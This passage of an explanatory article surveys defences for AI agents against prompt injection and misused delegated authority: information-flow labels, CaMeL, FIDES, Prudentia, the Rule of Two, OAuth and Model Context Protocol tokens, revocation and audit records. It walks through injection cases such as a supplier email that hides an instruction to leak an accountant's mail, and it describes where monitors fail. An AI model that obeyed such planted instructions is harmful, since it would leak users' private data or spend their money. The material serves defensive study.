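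It is also unclear whether a language model would take the price into account. It has no built-in incentive to save its budget, and one that saved too much might leave the task unfinished. The researchers propose testing agents with no price, with a simple instruction to use little access, with a visible price, and with a visible price plus an enforced budget. The outer limit, the budget and the forbidden combinations still apply if the agent ignores its prices, but they no longer help it choose a plan that needs less access.

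## How can a leak made of permitted steps be prevented?

Maya's assistant is allowed to read her mail and write to her supplier. Suppose an email from the supplier contains a hidden instruction to look up her correspondence with her accountant and include it in the reply. The assistant makes two tool calls, one to read mail and one to write to a permitted recipient. A monitor that checks each call separately allows both, and the supplier learns how much Maya can afford to pay.

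In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses harmful combinations, because each permission can look harmless by itself. He proposes supplementing least privilege with least autonomy, which limits what an agent can achieve by combining its permissions with one another and with those of any agents it can influence.

The theory arranges a company's resources in a tree and measures how far apart two permitted actions are:

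d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, with 0 for the whole company. *F* rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's example, one agent is allowed to write audit evidence in the compliance department and read legal files in another division. Only the whole company contains both, so *D* is 0. With *F* at 1.75, the distance is 0.875. The company sets a limit of 0.5, so the two permissions together break the rule, though neither would alone.

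Parisel has not tested the theory on real systems, and the measure could still miss Maya's leak. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so if the company lists her mailbox as one resource, reading and sending mail would look safe together. Banning that combination would also stop the assistant from answering any mail. To stop only the leak, the monitor has to determine whether a message depends on something the recipient isn't allowed to read.

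### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels data by source and permitted audience, and enforces the labels wherever the data goes. Denning worked out the underlying mathematics in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents using two labels. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. The trust label, usually called an integrity label, marks the data as untrusted if an outsider could have tampered with it.

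When the assistant merges two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces were:

(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Here *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is the trust label, with "untrusted" ranking below "trusted". Software can't reliably work out which parts of a context window influenced a model's output, so the output gets the merged label of everything in the window.

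Suppose Maya asks the assistant to answer the supplier's question about a delivery. The software treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Maya has marked her accountant's mail as trusted. The table shows how the context window's label changes as the assistant reads.

| What the assistant reads | Permitted readers afterwards | Trust label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's request | Anyone | Trusted |
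| The supplier's email | Maya, supplier | Untrusted |
| The accountant's email | Maya | Untrusted |

Before each tool call, the monitor applies one of two rules. The assistant may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader, and it may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the context is trusted.

After reading the supplier's email, the assistant cannot pay an invoice, but it can reply, because the supplier may read everything in the context window. If the hidden instruction leads the assistant to open the accountant's email, Maya becomes the only person permitted to read everything in the window, so the monitor blocks the reply even if it doesn't recognise the instruction as hostile. Rewording the accountant's figures doesn't get around the block, because a paraphrase gets the same label as an exact copy.

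Maya may sometimes want to send the supplier those figures. The monitor in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a message that satisfies either rule. If Maya asks to send the figures and the window contains no outside text, the monitor treats the disclosure as intentional.

When a single tool call both reads and sends data, the monitor has to take into account the label of the data the call will read before letting it run. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. A monitor that checks only what is already in the context window would approve the call, because the ledger isn't there yet.

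### CaMeL: plan first, read later

With these rules alone, a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks every later payment. One remedy is to keep the email away from the model that makes decisions. In 2023, Simon Willison described the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and uses tools while a second model without tools reads untrusted text.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. Suppose Maya asks it to send the supplier the delivery date from her latest order:

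1. The planning model sees only Maya's request. It writes a short program that finds the order, extracts the date and sends it to the supplier.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps and records where each value came from.
3. The second model reads the order and returns the date. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the order cannot make it send anything.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks whether data from that source may go to that recipient.

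Text in the order can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. The text can still corrupt a value, for example by making the second model return the wrong date. If the program takes a recipient's address from an email, an attacker may be able to change the address too, so the interpreter also checks where the data is going.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, however, report that defences of this kind, including CaMeL, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

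Part of that drawback probably comes from fixing the plan in advance. A request such as "do what my accountant's email asks" is hard for CaMeL because the right steps depend on text that is kept from the planning model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also identifies a weakness in the interpreter, which runs a restricted form of Python. It recommends a simpler language built for security, because some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

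### FIDES: hide only what would change the label

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, gives the planning model more freedom. It replaces a tool result with a placeholder only if showing the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing the result. It can also open the placeholder, but the context then takes on the result's label, which may block some later actions.

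As an intermediate option, the planning model can query a second model about the hidden text and limit the answer to a fixed format. For example, the second model might check whether an email contains a meeting request and be allowed to return only "yes" or "no". The answer still comes from untrusted text, but the format leaves no room for an instruction, so a policy may allow the assistant to act on it.

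A one-word answer can still do a lot of damage. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking whether a draft is approved for release outside the company. A false "yes" could lead to the release of confidential data, so the policy also has to consider whether the source has any authority to answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs.

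| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With label checks, the ordinary agent lost most of its usefulness in banking and Slack, and FIDES recovered part of it. FIDES did worse on travel, where the policy allowed many tools even in an untrusted context and the model often handled placeholders badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled them better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

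Without checks, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded, and 21 succeeded against FIDES, which shows that hiding text helps but isn't enough. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent, by the researchers' count.

That zero depends on two choices. The researchers inspected and excluded three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's scoring had counted as successful. More importantly, they marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The monitor was therefore set up with advance knowledge of where attacks could appear, and an owner who wrongly marks a source as trusted won't get the same protection.

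### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a simpler design rule that needs no labels. It allows an unsupervised agent to have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Maya's assistant had all three when it leaked the accountant's email, and she could remove any one of them. An assistant that summarises all her mail but can't send anything has the first two. One that answers suppliers without seeing the rest of her mailbox has the first and third. One that works only with her own files and mail from trusted colleagues can safely have the second and third, at least as far as prompt injection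 is concerned.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply when designing an agent, but it is coarse. It would require supervision for the whole session, whereas information-flow control would let the assistant reply to the supplier until it opened the accountant's email. The rule's third property is also easy to overlook. In the EchoLeak case, merely displaying Copilot's answer sent data to an outside server.

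Two properties can be enough to cause harm. An assistant that reads suppliers' mail and can change Maya's calendar could delete her appointments even without access to confidential files.

### Labels that block too much

Merging labels can only remove readers and lower trust, so labels tend to become more restrictive as a task goes on. If the assistant reads one email shared with Tom and another shared with the accountant, it can no longer write to either of them, even to say that Maya is running late. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no sequence of further reads can clear a message that the monitor has blocked because of its label.

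The APPA system lets the assistant read risky material in a temporary copy of the session. Reading it makes the copy's label more restrictive but leaves the original session's label unchanged. The copy can return only an answer in an approved format, such as one item from a fixed list. A hostile email could still make the copy choose the wrong item, and APPA does not treat the answer as trusted merely because it has the right format.

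APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in its main tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.23%. But the runs came from a limited set of controlled scenarios, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of attacks.

The labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to merging. When the freelance designer emails Maya an invoice, its permitted readers are the designer and Maya, so the assistant can't forward it to her accountant. This is a false denial. A list of readers doesn't include the purpose or condition that makes this disclosure appropriate, so someone has to add the accountant to the list or approve an exception.

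### Who approves the exceptions?

Label checks can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair because the agent with no defence never had to ask a person for approval, whereas many real products ask before every consequential action. They reran AgentDojo with that requirement. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

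| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that always asks | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Measured this way, label checks let the ordinary agent finish nearly 50% more tasks without approval, and FIDES and Prudentia more than double its total. The approval counts are averages over five runs. Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES here, but with o4-mini it needed 19.2 to FIDES's 36.8.

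Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse data, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose a colleague emails Maya a list of ten jobs for the assistant that each need a trusted context. She can approve ten actions or endorse the email once. Endorsing it is quicker, but if she overlooks an eleventh instruction hidden in the email, the assistant can carry that out without asking her again.

Prudentia does not offer the equivalent for secrets, declassification, which would let more people read a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues think that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each message. APPA similarly ties an approval to one exact call. If Maya approves sending a particular paragraph to the supplier, the assistant can't change the recipient or reuse the approval.

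All of this depends on the approver making good decisions. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop hostile ones, but the human reviewers in Anthropic's test missed most of the planted commands. Fewer prompts might help people pay attention, but the AgentDojo experiments didn't test that. APPA also lets a language model act as the approver. The monitor still limits what the model may approve, but its decisions within those limits are only as reliable as its judgement.

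### Harm without a forbidden flow

An attacker can do harm by changing what the user reads. Suppose Maya asks for a summary of the day's mail, and an email from the supplier causes the second model to falsely describe an invoice as overdue and already agreed. FIDES can show her the summary without any data reaching the wrong person. If she believes the summary and orders the payment, the monitor allows the payment because her own request is trusted.

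Costa and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of an email that makes a summary come out empty. They excluded some attacks from their count, including ones that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking a secret. A stricter policy could require the content of a message to be trusted as well, but then the assistant could not send anyone a summary of outside mail.

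Hiding text from the planning model can also lead it to act on too little information. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was untrusted, so FIDES hid it. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The password change broke no rule, because the context was still trusted.

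The agent's choices can reveal a secret even when its messages don't contain it. If the assistant cancels Tom's Thursday meeting only when Maya has a job interview, Tom can learn about the interview from the cancellation, however blandly it is worded. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues say preventing it would essentially mean banning any visible action after the agent has read something secret, which would make most assistants useless.

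Some newer systems address other gaps. According to Zhou and Zhang, GAAP keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, so a monitor can take earlier sessions into account. LLMbda has computer-checked proofs about how protected inputs can affect what an observer sees, but they cover a mathematical model of an agent, not every detail of a real one.

### When the request comes from the wrong person

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the user is trusted. They protect Maya from text in her mail, but not from Tom if the software treats him as the user.

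Suppose Tom asks the assistant to send him the accountant's email. If his request counts as trusted, so does the context, and the monitor classifies the disclosure as intentional under Kolluri and colleagues' either-or rule. Requiring every recipient to be a permitted reader would stop the disclosure, because Tom isn't one. But this requirement doesn't apply to payments, so he could still get the assistant to buy his lunch.

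FIDES also treats user messages as public by default. If Maya tells the assistant directly that she has a job interview, the software would have to label that message private to keep it from Tom.

Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed trust label that could help, although their experiments used only "trusted" and "untrusted". It lists everyone who could have contributed to the data, and merging two pieces of data combines their lists:

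W = W₁ ∪ W₂

The gateway could label each message with the sender's authenticated identity. A payment would require *W* to contain only Maya, while a question about her free hours could also come from Tom. The monitor could then enforce the difference between Maya and Tom in Maya's table, which a single "trusted" label can't express.

This rule would be too strict if Maya had agreed that Tom could spend 20 euros on lunch. The payment would depend on messages from both of them, so the monitor would block it. To allow it, the software would need a record of the limited authority Maya had given Tom.

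## How can a person pass limited authority to an agent, and that agent to another?

Before Maya's assistant buys Tom a 20-euro lunch, its software needs a record that Maya authorised Tom to spend up to 20 euros. Passing authority to an agent raises the same problem. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to book a trip to Lisbon, and the assistant hands the flights to a second agent that specialises in travel. The travel site has never dealt with that agent, so it needs a way to check that the agent's authority comes from Maya and what its limits are.

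### What a shared password hides

Maya could give the assistant her password for the travel site. The site then couldn't distinguish the assistant's logins from hers, so it couldn't hold the assistant to a lower spending limit than hers, and its log would record her as the buyer of everything the assistant bought. She could shut the assistant out only by changing her password. A long-lived key, a secret that a program uses instead of a password, causes the same problems if it carries all of Maya's rights. Anyone who copies it can use it for any task until someone cancels it.

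*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a physician whose AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard note that it did not use all the information. The physician overlooks the note. If the login had identified the user as a text-only agent, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

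South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. They propose a signed credential that identifies the agent and the user and lists the permissions and their limits. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins and for access between applications. A user could issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service would reject an agent's attempt to fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

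They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and people can inspect. Someone needs to inspect these rules because signing a badly translated one makes it look official without correcting the mistake.

### Each agent gets less

Suppose Maya's employer lets her spend up to 2,000 euros on a trip. The assistant needs only part of that authority, and the booking agent needs even less. Each can receive an access token, a digital credential that a service checks before carrying out a request.

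| | Maya herself | Assistant's token | Booking agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (whose authority it is) | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Acting agent | None | Assistant | Booking agent, engaged by the assistant |
| Permitted actions | Search, book, change and cancel trips | Search and book flights and hotels | Search and book flights |
| Intended service | Any site the company approves | Travel site | Travel site |
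| Spending limit | 2,000 euros | 800 euros | 400 euros |
| Expiry | When she leaves the company | Friday, 18:00 | Today, 18:00 |

Narrowing authority each time someone passes it on is known as attenuation. If *P* is the set of permitted actions, *b* the spending limit and *t* the expiry time, the booking agent's token (2) has to satisfy these conditions relative to the assistant's (1):

P₂ ⊆ P₁, b₂ ≤ b₁, t₂ ≤ t₁

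The travel site will refuse if the booking agent tries to reserve a hotel or buy a 450-euro flight. Another service will reject the token because it names the travel site. If hostile text takes over the booking agent, the damage is limited to 400 euros' worth of unwanted flights.

These conditions would also let the assistant pass on all its access, since an identical token is no wider than its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, requires an agent that hands on part of a task to grant only the access that part needs, so that an attacker who captures the last agent in the chain doesn't gain everything held further up. This means working out what the subtask needs, and software often got such judgments wrong in Noyan's tests. The framework also suggests "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others.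 The assistant might be competent to buy a flight but not to judge whether a booking agent is trustworthy, in which case it would need an outside check before delegating.

To enforce a spending limit, some service has to keep a running total of everything bought under Maya's grant, including purchases by agents further down the chain. Comparing two tokens isn't enough. Suppose the assistant has an allowance of 800 euros and hires two booking agents, giving each a limit of 800 euros. Both tokens satisfy the conditions, but together the agents can spend 1,600 euros. A token also doesn't change as its holder spends, so two purchases of 300 euros would each look acceptable under a 400-euro limit.

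That service must also avoid approving two purchases at once based on the same remaining balance. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets and session history to reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes the software makes these decisions one at a time.

### Exchanging one token for another

With OAuth, a user can give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The server issues a token, which the application presents with its requests.

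An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020, can produce the booking agent's token:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server its own token, which represents Maya, and a second token that identifies the booking agent.
2. It asks for a new token that the booking agent can use at the travel site, with permission only to search for and book flights.
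3. The server checks both tokens against its policy. It then issues a token with Maya as the subject and the booking agent as the current actor. The token can also list the assistant as an earlier actor.

The extension also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Maya. The travel site would then be unable to tell her from the agent, which was also the main problem with the shared password.

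Under RFC 8693, a service bases its access decision on the current actor and treats any earlier actors listed in the token as informational only. The travel site therefore won't compare the booking agent's token with the assistant's, so the authorization server has to narrow the agent's authority when it issues the token. The server's own policy determines how much. Scopes are usually short labels, such as "book flights", so a 400-euro limit needs an extra field that both the server and the travel site can interpret.

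With some other tokens, the holder can add restrictions without asking a server. Zhou and Zhang mention CAPMAS, which uses tokens called Macaroons in this way. The cryptography keeps later agents from removing a restriction, but it can't correct initial permissions that were too broad. In CAPMAS, software chooses those initial permissions by matching the meaning of the task.

Most OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, so one precaution is to keep them away from the agent. In SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, a separate program holds the credentials and carries out only operations that match a standardized description the user approved.

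### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 version, makes authorization optional. Tool servers that communicate over the web should follow the rules if they support authorization. A tool server that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the agent's software should instead take credentials from its local environment. Those credentials could include the kind of long-lived key that makes Maya and her assistant look alike.

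Over the web, the assistant's first contact with a protected tool server goes roughly like this:

1. The tool server refuses the request. It indicates where to find its authorization server and should also list the scopes the request needs.
2. The assistant's software opens a page in Maya's browser, and she approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token, which the assistant's software sends with every later request.
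4. The tool server checks that the token is valid, covers the request and was issued for this particular server.

The tool server may still refuse a request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the protocol from Anthropic, the server enforces its own local policy as well as the scopes in the token.

Binding a token to one service protects Maya from a dishonest tool. Suppose she connects her assistant to a weather service whose operator tries to use her token at the travel site. If the token names the weather service, the travel site must reject it. To get such a token, the assistant's software must name the weather service both when it asks for Maya's approval and when it collects the token. It must do so even if the authorization server ignores the name. The protection is therefore incomplete until authorization servers support it, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization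 Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges.

The same document forbids a tool server from passing the assistant's token to another service. If the travel site needs to contact an airline, it must get a separate token from the airline's authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), passing tokens through would undermine controls such as limits on the number of requests and could leave the tool server unable to tell which client was calling.

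The rules also allow an assistant's permissions to grow during a session, which is the opposite of attenuation. If the assistant tries to book a flight with a token that covers only searches, the tool server should refuse and list the missing permission. The assistant's software should then request a token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This spares Maya from approving the same access repeatedly, but by the end of a long session the token may permit much more than the current step needs. Using a separate token for each task would limit some of this growth.

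Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these connections can span several systems and organisations, which makes it harder to track whom each party trusts. An assistant may deal with several authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one could try to obtain a code or token issued by another. The July version of the Model Context Protocol therefore requires the assistant's software to record which server it expects an answer from and to reject an answer that identifies a different one. The protocol also recommends short-lived tokens, since requests with a stolen token look legitimate.

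In a company, the person whose account the agent uses may never see an approval page. An extension that Model Context Protocol now describes as stable lets an organisation set up connections centrally, so they are ready when employees first log in. This is convenient, and the employer may well have the right to decide, but a token obtained this way shows only that the company approved the access. The employee may not know that the connection exists.

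The rules cover one client and one tool server at a time. They don't specify how the assistant should pass part of Maya's authority to a booking agent, so a longer chain also needs token exchange or another mechanism.

### Checking the whole chain at the moment of use

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that tokens suit long chains of delegation. A token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while an agent may bring in other agents or choose actions that nobody listed in advance. They propose keeping a live map of who has delegated authority to whom and consulting it whenever an agent acts.

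The map adds agents to the access rules a company already has. For a given file, the set of people and agents allowed to read it is

H ∪ (S ∩ D)

Here *H* is everyone the existing rules allow to access the file. *S* is the set of agents with an active session in the part of the company that the file belongs to, and *D* is the set of agents connected by an unbroken chain of delegations to a person in *H*. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents in this way leaves people's own access unchanged, and that an agent can't gain access without a chain leading back to a person who has it.

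Delegation can be limited in several ways. Maya could let the assistant pass authority on only once, so that it could delegate to a booking agent but the booking agent could not delegate further. She could make the permission valid only on the company network or only for an hour. The company could also require two people to approve it. What counts as "narrower" authority depends on the field, so the designer of each system has to define it.

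In their example, a developer called Alice delegates work to a planning agent, which gives a second agent permission to read documents and a third permission to change code. A document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code. The instruction may influence the second agent, but that agent has no permission to access the code, so the attempt fails if every access goes through the check. The document could still mislead the planner through the second agent's summary, and the third agent does have permission to change code.

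When people share an agent, the published check verifies that someone in the chain may read the file, but not that this person made the current request. Suppose Maya and Tom both delegate to the same assistant, and only Maya may read a certain folder. The check would let the assistant open that folder while working for Tom in the same part of the company. A system could prevent this, another case of the confused deputy problem, by giving the assistant a separate identity for each person it serves or by tying each check to the person whose request started the session.

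Checking the map seems fast enough for ordinary use. In the largest file-sharing test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, adding delegation increased the median time for a check by 30%, to just under 7 milliseconds. The average time more than doubled because some checks were much slower. The test used synthetic data and did not measure how well the system withstands attackers.

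### Cancelling a trip halfway

Suppose Maya cancels the trip at 14:00, while the booking agent is still comparing fares. The agent's token expires at 18:00. If the travel site checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the agent can still buy tickets for another four hours.

Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the delay. If each one lasts ten minutes and the authorization server stops issuing new ones, the booking agent loses access by 14:10. The server must also cancel any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an application uses to obtain new access tokens. Alternatively, the travel site could check the token with the authorization server before every sale. A cancellation would then take effect at once, but the site's operator would have to decide whether to stop selling when the server was unavailable. Services can also notify one another of security events through the Continuous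 Access Evaluation Profile, a technical standard.

Cancelling the assistant's authority should also cancel any authority it passed on. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that invalidate tokens along the whole chain when software detects suspicious behaviour. But if a colleague of Maya's has engaged the same booking agent, his trip should still go ahead. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes one link from a map of delegations and leaves a shared agent's access in place as long as another valid path leads to that agent.

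Some effects of a permission continue after it ends. The booking agent may keep working if it isn't told that the plan has changed, and it may keep copies of information that it can no longer look up. Zhou and Zhang also point to repeated attempts. If the airline took the payment but its confirmation got lost, the agent doesn't know whether Maya has a ticket. Trying again could buy a second one, while stopping could leave her with a ticket that nobody cancels. Revoking the token doesn't resolve this, so someone with the authority to ask the airline has to do so.

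### When the grounds for a permission change

An agent's authority may need to shrink even if nobody withdraws it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that was tested in calm markets and allowed to trade without supervision. When prices begin to swing violently, the agent is unchanged and its test results are still genuine, but they don't apply to the new conditions.

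Shajari's system treats these as separate questions. A piece of evidence *e* supports the agent's authority at time *t* only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

where *X_t* describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. When evidence stops applying, the software works out which conclusions depended on it and how much authority the remaining evidence justifies. The trading agent might get a lower limit, need human approval for each order, or be restricted to giving advice. It can regain authority later, but never more than the limit its principal set.

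A change to the agent itself can have the same effect. If the booking agent's operator replaces its language model, the agent may keep the same name and credentials while earlier tests become irrelevant. The system would not automatically carry over the agent's old authority.

When an agent's authority changes, actions already under way need separate treatment. Each version of the agent's authority has a number, called an epoch. Suppose the software approves and queues a trade under epoch 41. Before the trade goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's limit, which starts epoch 42. The program at the exit compares the two epochs and rejects the trade, which then needs fresh approval. Shajari relates this to a case from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, in which a purchasing agent receives approval, the user's spending limit falls, and the agent completes the purchase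 with its old token.

Comparing the numbers isn't enough, because the authority could change between the comparison and the trade. The system that carries out the trade has to compare the numbers and make the trade in a single step, a stronger protection that Shajari did not test. The tests covered one trading set-up with a simulated broker, and showed that the software could reject an outdated order, reduce and restore authority, and ignore changes that didn't matter. The approach also depends on detecting the change, so if no sensor reports that the market has become volatile, the old epoch remains current.

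### Who authorized the flight?

If Maya later disputes a flight, she needs more than a log entry with her name on it. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

A useful record of the purchase might look like this:

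| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose authority did the agent use? | Maya's, under the company's travel policy |
| Who passed it on? | Maya to the assistant at 10:02, the assistant to the booking agent at 10:05 |
| What did the token allow? | Flights on the travel site, up to 400 euros, until 18:00 |
| What did the agent do? | Bought a seat to Lisbon for 310 euros at 10:20 |
| Which check allowed it? | The travel site's, under version 12 of its policy |
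| What influenced the choice? | Maya's request, two search results and a notice from a ticket seller |

The last row covers the origin of the information the agent used, and the other rows cover the delegation or the purchase made under it. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking both the delegation and the information's origin. The delegation record shows what authority was available, and the origin helps to establish whether the text that prompted the action came from a source entitled to use that authority. If the ticket seller's notice contained a hidden instruction, the delegation record alone would look normal.

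The agent shouldn't be able to edit this record, or whoever takes control of the agent could erase the evidence. The record should also store an identifier for the token instead of the token itself, since attackers can steal tokens from a server's logs.

Records become less direct as the chain grows. The assistant may have no way to observe agents further down the chain than the booking agent, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it check the booking agent's signed report about them. The signature proves who sent the report but not that it is accurate. They also worry that in a long chain nobody will be clearly responsible for the outcome. They propose setting points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An agent can't pay damages, so in practice the company that runs it would have to accept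 the liability.

### Where the standards stand

No finished standard yet covers the whole path from Maya to the booking agent's purchase. According to Shajari, NIST, the US standards agency behind the AI Agent Standards Initiative, has published a concept paper that treats agent identity and authorization as an emerging standards problem. A concept paper is an early step toward a standard and does not specify what companies should build.

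Several proposals are circulating as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. Shajari describes one on agent authentication and authorization, which covers agents' identities, the context they receive with a delegated task, and how their privileges are reduced as conditions change. The Agent Action Decision Protocol separates an agent's general permissions from the decision about a particular action with particular values. That decision can take into account the remaining budget or a withdrawn approval. This draft is an individual's submission, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

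The next version of the Model Context Protocol is due on 30 March 2027, instead of the earlier target of December 2026. While the proposals are still changing, a company can use OAuth for individual connections, but it has to agree with its partners on the meaning of details such as a spending limit shared by several agents.

### Does a valid token show that the action was intended?

A valid token shows that an authorization server granted certain permissions and that they have not expired, but not that Maya wanted this particular flight. Similarly, Leong's monitor allowed planted deletions that satisfied its rules.

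Even without an attacker, an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the person didn't intend. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to get her to Lisbon for a conference that starts on Tuesday morning. The assistant tells the booking agent that she has to arrive on Tuesday, and the booking agent buys a cheap flight that lands in the evening. Maya misses the opening day, even though both tokens are valid and the price is within the limit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such misunderstandings can spread quickly down a chain if each agent carries out any request that breaks no rule. They want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a human, even when the request is permitted.

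Maya's approval of the exact purchase, including the airline, date, arrival time and price, would be better evidence of her intention. The travel site should display those details itself, because a mistaken or hijacked agent could describe the flight wrongly. Even then, the approval shows only that she pressed the button, perhaps out of habit. The 400-euro limit may be enough protection for a ticket she can cancel free of charge, but it makes sense to ask her before buying a non-refundable one.
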